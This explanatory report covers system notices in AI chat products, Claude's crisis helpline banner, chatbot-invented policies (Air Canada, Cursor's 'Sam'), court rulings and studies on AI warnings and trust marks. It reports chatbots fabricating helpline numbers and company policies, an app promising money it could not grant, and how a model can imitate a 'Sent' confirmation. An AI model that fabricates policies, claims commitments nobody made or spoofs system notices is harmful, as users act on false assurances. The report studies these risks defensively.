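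These notices cover Anthropic's own apps. A developer who builds a separate product on Claude has to set up any switching. Until then, a blocked request returns status code 200, the web's standard code for success, along with a reason for stopping. A product that checks only the status code could treat the block as a normal reply. Even if the developer handles the block properly, the user learns of a switch only if the developer's renderer displays it.

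Copilot may be moving away from naming models. Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names* reports that around 7 July 2026 the menu in Microsoft 365 Copilot replaced GPT version names with options such as "Quick Response" and "Think Deeper". The names returned for at least some users a day later. If they disappear permanently, the confirmation "Regenerated with GPT-4" might become "Regenerated with Think Deeper", which would identify the setting but not the model.

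### A line anyone can type

The framework's confirmation is a small icon and a short line of text, with no background, border or card. A model can imitate it with a tick and some bold type, as easily as it can write "✓ Sent".

If Copilot's renderer follows the framework, the copy would still differ from a real notice. The copy would appear inside Copilot's bubble, under its avatar, while the real notice would appear outside the bubble. The real notice also has its own text colour, which ordinary Markdown can't set. But users have to know these differences and look for them, and at the bottom of a long reply the avatar may have scrolled off the screen.

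The framework also makes real notices impossible to select as text, so a user could detect an imitation by dragging the cursor across it. Few users would think to try this, and the restriction also prevents them from copying a real confirmation into an email as proof. A working "Undo" link is a better test, because only the product's software can reverse a save. However, the link is optional, and a model can write a link with the same word that leads somewhere else.

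The banner is the hardest design to copy. It has a coloured background and stays fixed at the top of the chat, where the model's replies can't appear. The framework reserves it for conditions that affect the whole conversation, such as "Mona Kane shared this chat with you". Confirmations, which a model has more opportunities to imitate, get the plainest design. One remedy would be to list recent confirmations in a fixed panel beside the chat, so that users treated a confirmation in the conversation as genuine only if it also appeared there. Another is to reserve a mark that the model cannot set, as Proof-Carrying Numbers does for individual figures.

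The framework's bold type would make a notice like "Saved: Refund approved by bank.pdf" even more misleading. It puts names in bold and the software's own words in regular type, so an agent named "Approved by IT" would appear as "Saved as **Approved by IT**", and readers would notice the unchecked part first. Putting the name in quotation marks and bolding "Saved as" instead would make it clearer which words came from the software.

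Researchers could test how much this separation matters by showing one group of users a real notice below Copilot's reply and another group the same words inside the reply, then asking both groups whether the agent exists and what they would do next. If the two groups answered alike, removing the avatar and bubble would not have been enough to make users treat the notice differently from the model's text. The same test would be worth running on notices where a mistake could do more harm than losing an agent, such as the helpline banners that Claude displays in a crisis.

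## Crisis helpline banners in Claude

When a conversation in Claude touches on suicide or self-harm, Anthropic's software may show a banner with ways to reach a helpline. Anthropic explains in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a page for users, that the banner comes from "a separate detection system" and not from Claude. A user can't tell whether a phone number is right by looking at it, and someone in distress may not try a second number if the first is wrong.

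### From a message to a phone number

Suppose a user in Leeds writes late at night that they can't see a reason to go on. The process runs roughly like this:

1. According to Anthropic, a small classifier scans active chats on Claude.ai for moments when further resources could help.
2. If the classifier flags the conversation, the software displays the banner.
3. The software picks services for the user's location. In Britain these include the Samaritans. For the United States, Anthropic lists the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline and the Crisis Text Line.
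4. The user can call, text or chat with a trained person, or dismiss the banner.

Claude writes its own reply separately, and that reply may also contain helpline details.

The helplines in the banner come from a directory kept by ThroughLine, a company that supplies crisis resources to online platforms. ThroughLine says it lists more than 1,500 verified services in over 170 countries and maintains the directory daily. Its customers can embed a ready-made panel in their product or have their own software fetch the data.

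The banner therefore combines three things with different sources.

| Part of the banner | Where it comes from | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it appears | The classifier's estimate | It misses someone at risk, or interrupts a novelist |
| Which country's services it lists | The user's location | The user is travelling, or software hides where they are |
| The names and numbers | ThroughLine's directory | A service closes or changes its number before the next check |

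The helpline number in the banner isn't written by a language model, so a model can't add an extra digit to it. A classifier makes a statistical guess about whether to show the banner, and Anthropic deliberately leans towards showing it. The classifier also looks for fiction about suicide and for people asking how to help someone else. Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer support they don't need than miss someone who could use it.

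Some invented figures show the effect of that choice. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations involve a person at risk. The classifier catches 90 of them and also flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 conversations. The banner then appears 1,089 times, and about 8% of the people who see it are at risk. The ten at-risk people the classifier missed don't see it. Because most people who see the banner are not at risk, it isn't a finding about the user, and its wording should offer help without implying a diagnosis. The helpline number is equally valid in all 1,089 cases.

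Anthropic's December 2025 account of the system gives no accuracy figures for the classifier. It does give scores for Claude's replies, but these don't apply to the banner. For example, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk and in 86% of longer test conversations.

A test of another company's banner suggests how erratically such banners can appear. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health assistant 14 descriptions of patients with suicidal thoughts, each in 16 variants. A "Help is available" banner linking to 988 appeared for only four of the 14. For one patient it appeared in all 16 variants, but when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description, it appeared in none. It also appeared more reliably for a patient who had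 not thought about a method than for patients who had. Claude's classifier may do better or worse, but a correct number doesn't help someone whose message fails to trigger the banner.

### When the chatbot supplies the number

The alternative is to let the model give helpline details in its own words. Hart tested this for The Verge in December 2025 (*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers*). Hart, who was in London, told various chatbots that he was thinking of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line number.

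| First response | Chatbots |
| --- | --- |
| Correct British services | ChatGPT, Gemini |
| US lines | Character.AI, Claude, DeepSeek, Earkick, Therachat, Ash |
| No number | Replika, Meta AI, Grok |

Some chatbots that gave US lines added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Replika, a companion app, answered his disclosure with "I like my name" and gave British numbers only when he repeated the request. Meta said a technical fault, since fixed, had caused its chatbot to refuse.

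This was one reporter testing one message, and a chatbot can answer the same message differently the next time. The result is still awkward for Anthropic, because Claude gave helplines for the wrong country even though it could work out Hart's location when he asked. Hart doesn't mention seeing a banner in Claude.

A larger test had similar results. According to Scienceline, New York University's student science magazine, researchers tested 29 chatbots and rated none of them adequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, Scienceline singles out 18 for the phone numbers they gave first.

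When Futurism posed as a customer threatening suicide, Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, repeatedly made up phone numbers with too many digits. The first one Futurism printed led to an automated error message. Rufus also called the US lifeline by a name it had dropped in 2022. Soon after Futurism contacted Amazon, many of the answers changed to what looked like a prewritten message with the correct number. If the message was prewritten, Amazon fixed the problem by supplying the number itself instead of having the model generate it, much as Anthropic does with its banner.

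The model's reply often contains no helpline number. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* compared six models in 2025. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT encouraged people to seek help in every response, but specific resources such as hotline numbers were much rarer, and Grok 3 gave none. More recently, Scale AI, a company that tests and supplies data for AI models, tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a study called DistressBench. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reports that in about 35% of the test conversations the models recognised the user's distress but didn't refer them to help. The problem was worst in conversations with several exchanges.

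That pattern is a fairly good argument for the banner. The models in Scale AI's test had already detected the distress, as a classifier would. Software that displays a helpline whenever distress is detected would have shown one in those cases, whatever the reply left out.

### What assessors found, and what nobody has counted

Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, rated Claude's crisis response "strong and consistent" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Its testers used Claude in January and February 2026 with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, although Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. When testers signalled self-harm or a serious emergency, a panel let them call or text 988 without leaving the app. When one tester described symptoms of psychosis and refused to get help, the panel appeared and Claude kept urging them to get real help.

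The assessment doesn't count how often the panel appeared or failed to appear, so it can't supply the data missing from Anthropic's figures. It also describes a problem that the panel can't fix. Testers who had disclosed suicidal thoughts in one chat could open a new one and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. Even with its memory features on, Claude often failed to carry safety-related details from one chat to the next. A classifier that reads only the current conversation would also miss earlier disclosures, though Anthropic doesn't specify whether its classifier covers previous conversations.

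Even a correct helpline number may not be enough. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out that telling someone to call 988 isn't a safety plan. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one helper connects the person directly to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did this for suicide or self-harm. They add that some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. Anthropic now also links to a tool from Koko, a nonprofit, that lets users write a short safety plan in about five minutes. This partly addresses the objection, but users still have to act on their own.

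Anthropic does not appear to have published any figures on how often the banner appears or how many people use it. Its January transparency report (Anthropic, 2026) counts 1.45 million banned accounts and 52,000 appeals over six months, but does not count banners. Anthropic could easily count clicks, but finding out whether a call helped would be much harder because the company doesn't share conversations with the helplines and callers can stay anonymous. Protecting that privacy is probably more important than measuring whether calls help, but Anthropic could publish the number of displays and clicks without reducing it.

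### When the banner and the reply disagree

Hart found that a reply from Ash, a mental health app from Slingshot AI, conflicted with the app's own pop-up box. In late October 2025, Ash had given him only the US 988 line. When he tried again in December, the reply was just as wrong, but it now came with a pop-up that listed correct services for his location and a link for finding a helpline. Slingshot had evidently corrected the numbers shown in the pop-up without correcting those in the reply.

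Hart knew which number to trust because he was checking, but someone in distress might well try the one in the reply first. It answers the question they asked, and it comes from Claude, which they have been confiding in. A box that appears by itself can look like a standard disclaimer, though it has the advantage of a link to press. None of the tests above measured which one people follow. An experiment with calm volunteers could show which they notice, but it wouldn't reliably show what people do in a crisis. Ashleigh Golden, a psychologist whom Hart interviewed, warned that people in acute distress may lack the capacity to troubleshoot and may give up.

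After a user sees the crisis helpline banner, it doesn't appear again for about two hours, which can leave Claude's reply as the only source on the screen. For example, a user writing a story about a suicide might see the banner at 9:00 pm and dismiss it as irrelevant, then write at 9:40 that the story is about themselves. The banner isn't due back until about 11:00, so any helpline number they see in the conversation before then comes from Claude. They could still open the helpline directory themselves, but they would have to remember that it exists.

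In other conflicts, the helpline number is right but the rest of the reply is harmful. Axios' *Study* (2026) covers research in which chatbots urged a user to seek support and supplied harmful material in the same response. Common Sense Media saw Claude similarly give a warning and then instructions that undermined it. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) says such mixed messages may mislead people in crisis more than a refusal would, because people may take the warning as validation and still get the harmful content. A banner beside a harmful reply could make this worse by making the reply seem endorsed, although the classifier determines only whether to offer help.

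Anthropic could instruct Claude to leave out phone numbers and refer to the banner instead. But if the classifier had missed the conversation, Claude would refer to a banner that wasn't there. A more reliable design would give Claude a tool that displays the same panel. Either the classifier or Claude could then trigger it, and the number would always come from ThroughLine's directory. If the classifier missed 10% of people at risk and Claude missed 35%, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 3.5%. In practice they would probably miss many of the same people, those who only hint at what they mean, so the true figure would be between 3.5% and 10%.

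The software could also scan each reply for phone numbers and check them against the directory before displaying it. That would have caught Rufus's extra digits. Wrong-country numbers are harder to catch, because a user in Leeds may be asking on behalf of a sister in Tokyo, and a short number such as 988 can appear in a sentence about something else. If a number isn't in the directory, the software could show the panel next to it with a line such as "We couldn't check the number in this reply." A permanent help button would cover the two-hour gap without relying on a guess about the user's state of mind.

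### Links to official voting information

AI companies have treated elections in a similar way. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Anthropic announced a pop-up that would offer American users who asked about voting a link to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan group Democracy Works. OpenAI had ChatGPT refer people to CanIVote, a site run by state election officials, in the text of its replies. OpenAI later counted about a million such replies in the month before the vote, though this doesn't measure how many people followed the referral.

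Deciding when to show a voting link is easier than deciding when to show a crisis helpline banner, because people who want to know how to register usually ask outright, while people in distress often don't. An unwanted voting link is also unlikely to upset anyone, and a voter who gets a wrong answer has until the deadline to find out.

But unlike a helpline banner, a voting link doesn't display the information a user needs to check the reply. The banner shows the phone number, so a user can see at once if the reply gives a different one. If a chatbot writes that voter registration closes on 20 October and the official page gives 13 October, the user won't see the conflict without opening the page, and someone who already has an answer has little reason to open it. Air Canada's chatbot put a customer in this position when it described one refund rule and linked to a page that set out another.

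## Company chatbots: the Air Canada ruling and the evidence on warnings

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could still claim the lower fare by sending in a refund form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

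The words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to another Air Canada page, titled "Bereavement travel". Under the policy on that page, customers couldn't claim the fare after completing their trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions, applied for the refund on 17 November and didn't get it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal settled the dispute in a small-claims decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

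Moffatt also called the airline on 11 November to ask about the discount, but the call didn't clear up the mistake. An employee said each flight would cost about $380, but there was no evidence that the employee explained when to apply. In February 2023 an employee admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the chatbot's link to the policy page, and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

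### Why Moffatt didn't have to check

Moffatt's claim amounted to negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it carelessly told them something untrue or misleading, and that they reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

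Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline hadn't explained why its policy page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

The ruling mentions no label showing which of the two texts took precedence and no warning beside the chatbot, so it does not settle whether a line such as "This assistant can make mistakes" would have changed the result. Air Canada cited its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but that defence failed because the airline never filed the relevant part as evidence.

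Rivers ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages for the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost. (The two tickets listed in the ruling add up to $1,640.36, but the calculation uses $1,630.36, so the award looks $10 too small.) This small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts. Rivers also decided it on the documents alone, and Air Canada left several of its arguments unexplained, so a more thorough defence might do better elsewhere.

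### A chatbot of unknown design

Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, though news reports often group this case with language model errors. Moffatt used the chatbot 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots chose from replies that staff had written in advance. If this one did too, an employee wrote the 90-day sentence, perhaps from an older version of the policy.

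If the chatbot's reply was scripted, a "Written by AI" label would have been false. A "Written by our staff" label would have been true, but it wouldn't have made the refund rule any more accurate. A scripted reply is a system statement only if the software takes it from a record of the current rule. If Air Canada had stored its bereavement policy in one place and displayed it from there both on the page and in the chatbot, the two versions couldn't have differed.

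### The policy that "Sam" invented

In April 2025 a language model does seem to have been at fault. Customers of Cursor, Anysphere's AI tool for programmers, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that those who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was a chatbot, and the policy didn't exist. eWeek quotes an email to one customer that described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

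After a customer posted about this on Reddit and Hacker News, and others reported cancelling their subscriptions, Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell replied, "We have no such policy." The real cause was a bug that could create unwanted login sessions on slow connections, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report from The Register.

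Cursor's customers were in a harder position than Moffatt, who had a link to the correct rule. Companies don't list policies they don't have, so customers couldn't have found a page showing that Sam was wrong. Checking the sender wouldn't have helped, because the email came from Cursor's support address. Cursor's settings included a page showing a user's active sessions. A customer who saw several at once might have doubted the one-device rule, but only someone who knew the company's policies could say that it was false.

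Truell said that Cursor had begun labelling any AI-written replies from its support address. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, told her followers that users hate it when a machine poses as a human. The label deals with that complaint and may prompt some customers to ask for a person sooner, but a labelled email can still contain an invented policy.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

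In May 2026, a regional court in Munich considered the argument that users should check AI answers for themselves (LG München I, 2026). Two publishers had complained about AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and described dishonest practices. It also connected the publishers to companies they said they had nothing to do with. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source listed didn't mention the publishers.

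Google's lawyers argued that users could compare the overview with the links and knew they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a company remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. They compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. They said the overview made sense by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no reason to check it. They also noted that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to open every link.

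Companies could use the remark about a missing hint to argue that a prominent warning would have helped, but the judges' main point would apply with or without a warning. The ruling is a temporary injunction, and ASIS International reports that Google plans to appeal.

Four days later, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view in a dispute over trademarks and unfair competition. According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm Grünecker, the judges thought users understood AI summaries as drawn from other people's websites, and declined to treat them as Google's own commercial statements. That reasoning would hardly help an airline, since customers who ask its chatbot about refunds expect the airline's own rules.

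In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions, and its answer described a campus that didn't exist. When the user objected, the app promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court in China. The user sued there. Sixth Tone reports that the court rejected the claim because an AI can't make legally binding expressions of intent and the developer hadn't authorised it to make any on the company's behalf.

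This would be consistent with *Moffatt* even if both cases fell under the same legal system. Moffatt only had to prove that careless information from the airline had caused a financial loss, not that the chatbot had made a binding promise. Air Canada's chatbot was also describing the airline's own rules, while the Hangzhou app was describing a university's campuses. The app's promise resembles ChatGPT's assurance to Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation, because in both cases the model's output described a company commitment that nobody at the company had made.

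Courts have been less sympathetic to lawyers who rely on a chatbot than to customers who do. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* that courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing documents that cited cases an AI made up. Judges treated these as failures to check, since checking is part of a lawyer's job. A public database that the review cites had recorded 1,434 cases involving AI-made errors by May 2026, despite years of warnings to lawyers.

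Regulators have concentrated on what companies disclose and advertise. The review cites Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to inform users and make AI-generated content identifiable. Signed labels such as Content Credentials could help them comply. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission fined DoNotPay $193,000 for advertising its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Neither measure requires a company to show which of its chatbot's answers it has checked.

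### From doubt to decision

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" could protect a customer like Moffatt only if the customer doubted the 90-day rule, opened the policy page, found the sentence that contradicts it, and then acted differently, such as by asking for the fare before flying. In their review of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues call the doubt skepticism and the checking verification, which they divide into attempts and successes. They call the last step reliance, meaning whether the reply affects the decision.

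People who doubt a chatbot's answer may use it anyway, look for the correct rule and miss it, or reject the answer without checking anything.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 customers read a false refund rule. Of these, 300 doubt it, 150 look it up, 120 find the correct rule and 108 change their plans. The other 892 rely on the false rule. Now suppose a warning doubles the number of doubters to 600, but the same 150 people look it up. Researchers who measured only doubt would conclude that the warning worked, even though 892 customers would still rely on the false rule.

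Most of the 18 studies have the opposite gap. The review lists all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. In studies with this gap, researchers often couldn't tell whether participants who relied less on wrong answers had checked more or had just become warier of everything.

The studies also cover tasks as varied as choosing a car, diagnosing an illness, solving mazes and debating politics, but few involved a real company's chatbot answering customers. The review suggests that a company's branding may make it harder for people to judge how far to trust an answer. If so, a warning may work better in a plain laboratory interface than under an airline's logo, but nobody seems to have tested this.

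### What warnings and sources did in experiments

In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, either with or without the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes", which is almost exactly the line that many chat products display. According to the review, the warning made no significant difference to how much of ChatGPT's advice they took. The students may well have already known that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

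Spearing and colleagues taught participants to be wary of AI as a source of information before showing them false claims that an AI had written. The participants trusted AI less in general, but the false claims influenced their reasoning about as much as before. Likewise, in the example of 1,000 customers, doubt rises but decisions stay the same.

Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people AI advice on logic problems from a law school admissions test and on estimating quantities from pictures. The study tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest, and replies that implied the answer without stating it. Each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the experiment. But the methods generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad, and in some conditions participants became more confident after misjudging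 when to rely on the AI. A disclaimer that leads customers to ignore good advice as well as bad would be little help to someone who needs to know a deadline.

Hesitation alone doesn't protect people from false statements. Liu and colleagues recorded 77 participants as they solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model set up to include plausible errors. Among those who relied on the model most, one recurring pattern was to hesitate over a false statement and then accept it.

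Source citations did better. Kim and colleagues asked people to think aloud as they used a model's answers, then ran a large controlled experiment on what affected how much people relied on such answers. People relied more on answers that came with an explanation, whether right or wrong, but relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this is because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping the reader check it.

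The two court cases show the limits of that result. Moffatt had a link to the right page, but the ruling doesn't record whether it was opened. In the Munich case, anyone who opened the first source would have found a page about somebody else, which helps only a reader who notices that the publishers' names are missing. Providing a link makes checking easier but doesn't show that anyone has checked.

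Telling people where to look also makes checking easier. Cabrera, Perer and Hong gave participants descriptions of the kinds of cases in which an AI tended to fail. Across three tasks, those participants caught more of its errors and relied on it more appropriately. An airline could write "Our assistant sometimes gets refund deadlines wrong" and put the current deadline beside it. A company that knew about specific errors would probably prefer to fix them, but for those it can't fix, a specific warning is more useful than a general one.

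None of the studies in the review compared the same warning across different topics, so it is unclear whether customers already check an answer about refunds more carefully than one about baggage, or need the company to prompt them.

### When an AI declines to advise

Sam could have avoided the episode by replying that it had no information about a login policy. In an experiment mentioned in the review, an explicit statement that no data existed did change what people accepted. But according to the review, companies are unlikely to have their chatbots make such statements unprompted. A company that does so would also need to consider how customers will treat the answers the chatbot still gives.

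*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants picked an option, saw the AI's message, and could then change their choice. One group got advice on every question, while the other saw "No advice available." on two of the eight. The researchers told the second group that the AI gave advice when it judged its input to be useful, but they actually chose the two questions at random. Both groups got advice on the last two questions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

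| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 30% by self-rated financial skill (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The small fall among the less confident participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant. That difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, not on how well they chose.

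Sometimes withholding advice seems to have kept the confident participants from tiring of it. When their first choice was poor, those who always got advice took it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later. Among those who sometimes got none, the rate rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These figures come from only 182 answers. The confident participants also reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point gap.

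The advice was equally good in both groups, which is the most important detail for a company chatbot. People who thought themselves skilled accepted more of the advice after some silences, even though these were random and unrelated to its quality. They didn't report more confidence in the AI's recommendations, so they don't seem to have taken the silences as a sign that the remaining advice was better. The AI never gave bad advice, so Wolczynski and colleagues couldn't test whether people would have accepted bad advice more readily too.

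Customers who ask about an airline's refund rules do so because they don't know them, so they are probably closer to the less confident group. About seven in ten people in that group took the advice in either version. If customers behave similarly, a chatbot that sometimes says it has no answer will give them fewer invented policies but won't make them much more careful about the answers it does give.

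### The case for warnings

A company can add a one-line warning to every chatbot reply in an afternoon, long before it could connect the chatbot to an up-to-date record of its policies. The disclaimer in the 400-person experiment reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions. Even when the average effect is near zero, a few people may benefit, such as first-time users who have never heard that chatbots make things up. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people who know less about AI tend to be more receptive to it, and these users are the most likely to learn something from a warning.

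The law may also call for a warning. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reads recent Chinese rulings as favourable to AI providers that can show conspicuous, repeated warnings along with filters and reasonable technical safeguards. A company in China would therefore be unwise to omit the warning. In Canada, a warning might at least have helped Air Canada explain why customers should trust the policy page over the chatbot, particularly a warning that the policy page took precedence.

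But a company can weaken its own warning by advertising its assistant as reliable. Customers may reasonably believe the advertising rather than a warning in small print that the assistant makes mistakes.

A general warning also can't replace a verified mark, because it appears under right and wrong answers alike. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot answers 2,000 questions about company rules and gets 100 of them wrong. With the same warning under every answer, a customer still faces a 5% chance that any particular answer is wrong. Suppose instead that the software displays the matching passage from the company's policy whenever it can find one, and manages this for 90% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 1,715 answers have a passage beside them, and 5 of those, or 0.3%, are wrong. Of the 285 answers without a passage, 95, or one in three, are wrong. Because the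 mark appears selectively, it gives customers a reason to check those 285 answers and accept the rest without checking.

For Moffatt's question, the software could have copied the rule from the policy page and shown it directly below the chatbot's reply:

> From our bereavement travel policy: requests made after travel has been completed are not eligible.

The wording is invented, but the rule is the one on Air Canada's page. Moffatt would have seen the contradiction without opening a link. The company would need to ensure that the passage came from its current policy and that the model couldn't edit it. Proof-Carrying Numbers applies a similar idea to figures such as the 90 days, putting a verified mark on each one. But an exact quotation can still be the wrong one. If the chatbot had answered a question about bereavement fares with an accurate passage about ordinary refunds, the passage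 would have made a wrong answer more convincing.

A company would have to test the design with customers as well as against its own policies. In a medical study of 1,298 people that the review describes, AI models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using those models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Accurate information was available but did not inform people's decisions. A box containing the airline's own words could fail in the same way if customers mistook it for an advertisement or assumed that the airline was vouching for the whole reply. Many web users made a mistake like the second one when they took the browser padlock to mean that a site was honest.

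## Padlocks, verified site names and blue ticks: how people read trusted marks

The padlock was one answer to a problem older than the web. A screen shows whatever the running program draws, so a malicious program can draw an exact copy of the operating system's sign-in box and collect the password typed into it. To prevent this, a computer needs a *trusted path*, a channel between the system and its user that no other program can intercept or imitate.

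### A key combination that no program can catch

On Windows, the trusted path begins with Ctrl+Alt+Del. Microsoft's *Initializing Winlogon* describes how Winlogon, the component that handles sign-in, registers this combination when it starts, before any other program can. When someone presses the three keys, Winlogon switches the screen to a separate desktop reserved for sign-in and other secure dialogs. A program can copy the sign-in box exactly, but its fake disappears from view when the screen switches, and the program can't prevent that. Users can therefore rely on pressing the keys instead of judging how the box looks.

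Administrators can turn the requirement off. Microsoft's *Interactive logon* says the company added this option for people whose physical impairments make the key combination hard to press, and warns that using it exposes users to fake sign-in boxes.

Even when Windows is set to require Ctrl+Alt+Del before a password, a fake password box can skip that step and fool anyone who forgets to expect it. Eric Lawrence, who worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer, adds in *The Line of Death* (text/plain, 2017) that such gestures tend to confuse people and that designers often remove them later to tidy up the product.

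### The frame and the content area

Browsers have the same problem, since they display pages written by strangers. *Trusted Paths for Browsers* argues that a secure web session depends on signals that people can easily tell apart from a hostile site's imitations. Browsers try to provide these signals by reserving the frame at the top of the window for their own interface and leaving the content area to the site. Security designers call the border between the two the "line of death", because trusting anything below it is dangerous.

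The browser's frame isn't fully trustworthy either. The site chooses the icon and title on its tab and most of its address. In account-update.com/paypal.com, for example, the owner of account-update.com made up the "paypal.com" part. The domain does identify the site, but a genuine domain such as paypal-account.com may have nothing to do with PayPal.

A site can also mount a *picture-in-picture attack* by drawing a complete browser window, with its own address bar and padlock, inside the content area. Lawrence recalls visitors from a large financial company who had passed a printed screenshot of one around their information security department, where nobody could spot the fake. He saw it immediately because the inner window had Windows XP colours and the outer one had Windows Vista colours.

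Chrome on phones hides its address bar as the user scrolls. In *The inception bar*, Fisher (2019) showed that a page can then draw a fake bar in its place. Fisher caught himself using the fake bar even though he had built it.

Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI*, guidance for developers of the open-source browser on which Chrome is built, reports that users don't understand the border well. An element's position matters less to them than whether it looks familiar or contains cues such as a logo or an account name. For instance, the preview of a link's destination at the bottom left of the window looks official, but text/plain's *Security Surfaces* (2025) warns that a page can paint over that area and can change where a link goes as the user clicks on it. Chromium's developers once listed the parts of Chrome that users can rely on for security decisions, but Lawrence estimates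 that "approximately no one" has seen the list.

Outlook.com displayed the notice "This message is from a trusted sender" inside the area where the email appears, and phishers began to put copies of it at the top of their emails. Displaying a trusted notice inside the message area is the mistake that a chat product is most likely to repeat.

A copied notice of this kind can do more harm than some other fakes. If a website draws a false camera permission prompt and the user clicks "Allow", the site still doesn't get access, because only the browser can grant it. But a false "Sent 14:02" does harm as soon as the user believes it and closes the laptop.

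### The missing picture at the bank

In the mid-2000s several banks and other companies added a personal mark to their sign-in pages. The customer chose a picture, which the bank displayed above the password field at each login. The bank told customers not to type their password if the picture was missing, since a phishing site wouldn't know which one to show.

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, tested this with 67 customers of one bank that used such pictures. Each participant worked alone at a laptop on ordinary tasks, such as looking up an account balance. Twenty-eight used their own accounts, 19 played a doctor with a test account, and 20 played the same role but were also told that the doctor cared about password security. Software on the laptop removed one sign of safety after another, while the real connection to the bank stayed secure.

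| What participants saw | Entered their password anyway | Of those using their own accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No padlock and no "https" in the address | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Their chosen picture missing as well | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| A full-page security warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

(The totals shrink because the researchers left out people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.)

Some people may react to a missing padlock, but since none of the 63 participants did, a rate above about 5% is unlikely for people like these. They were mostly Harvard-area students, none studying computer science. Three other people refused to sign the consent form because of privacy concerns, and they might have been more careful. If all three had used their own accounts and stopped when the picture was missing, 23 of 28 would still have typed their passwords.

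Instead of the picture, participants saw a notice that the bank was upgrading its "award winning" feature and that they should contact customer service if their picture didn't return within 24 hours. The notice misspelled "maintenance" and was ordinary page text that a phisher could write, but it was apparently enough to explain the missing picture. The study had no group who saw the picture missing without an explanation, so it can't show how much difference the notice made.

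The pictures also led at least one participant to ignore the browser's warning page, because the right picture appeared afterwards. The banks had encouraged this trust in the pictures. Bank of America, for example, told customers that if they recognised their picture, they could be sure they were on the genuine site. But an attacker who relays traffic between the customer and the bank can also display the right picture.

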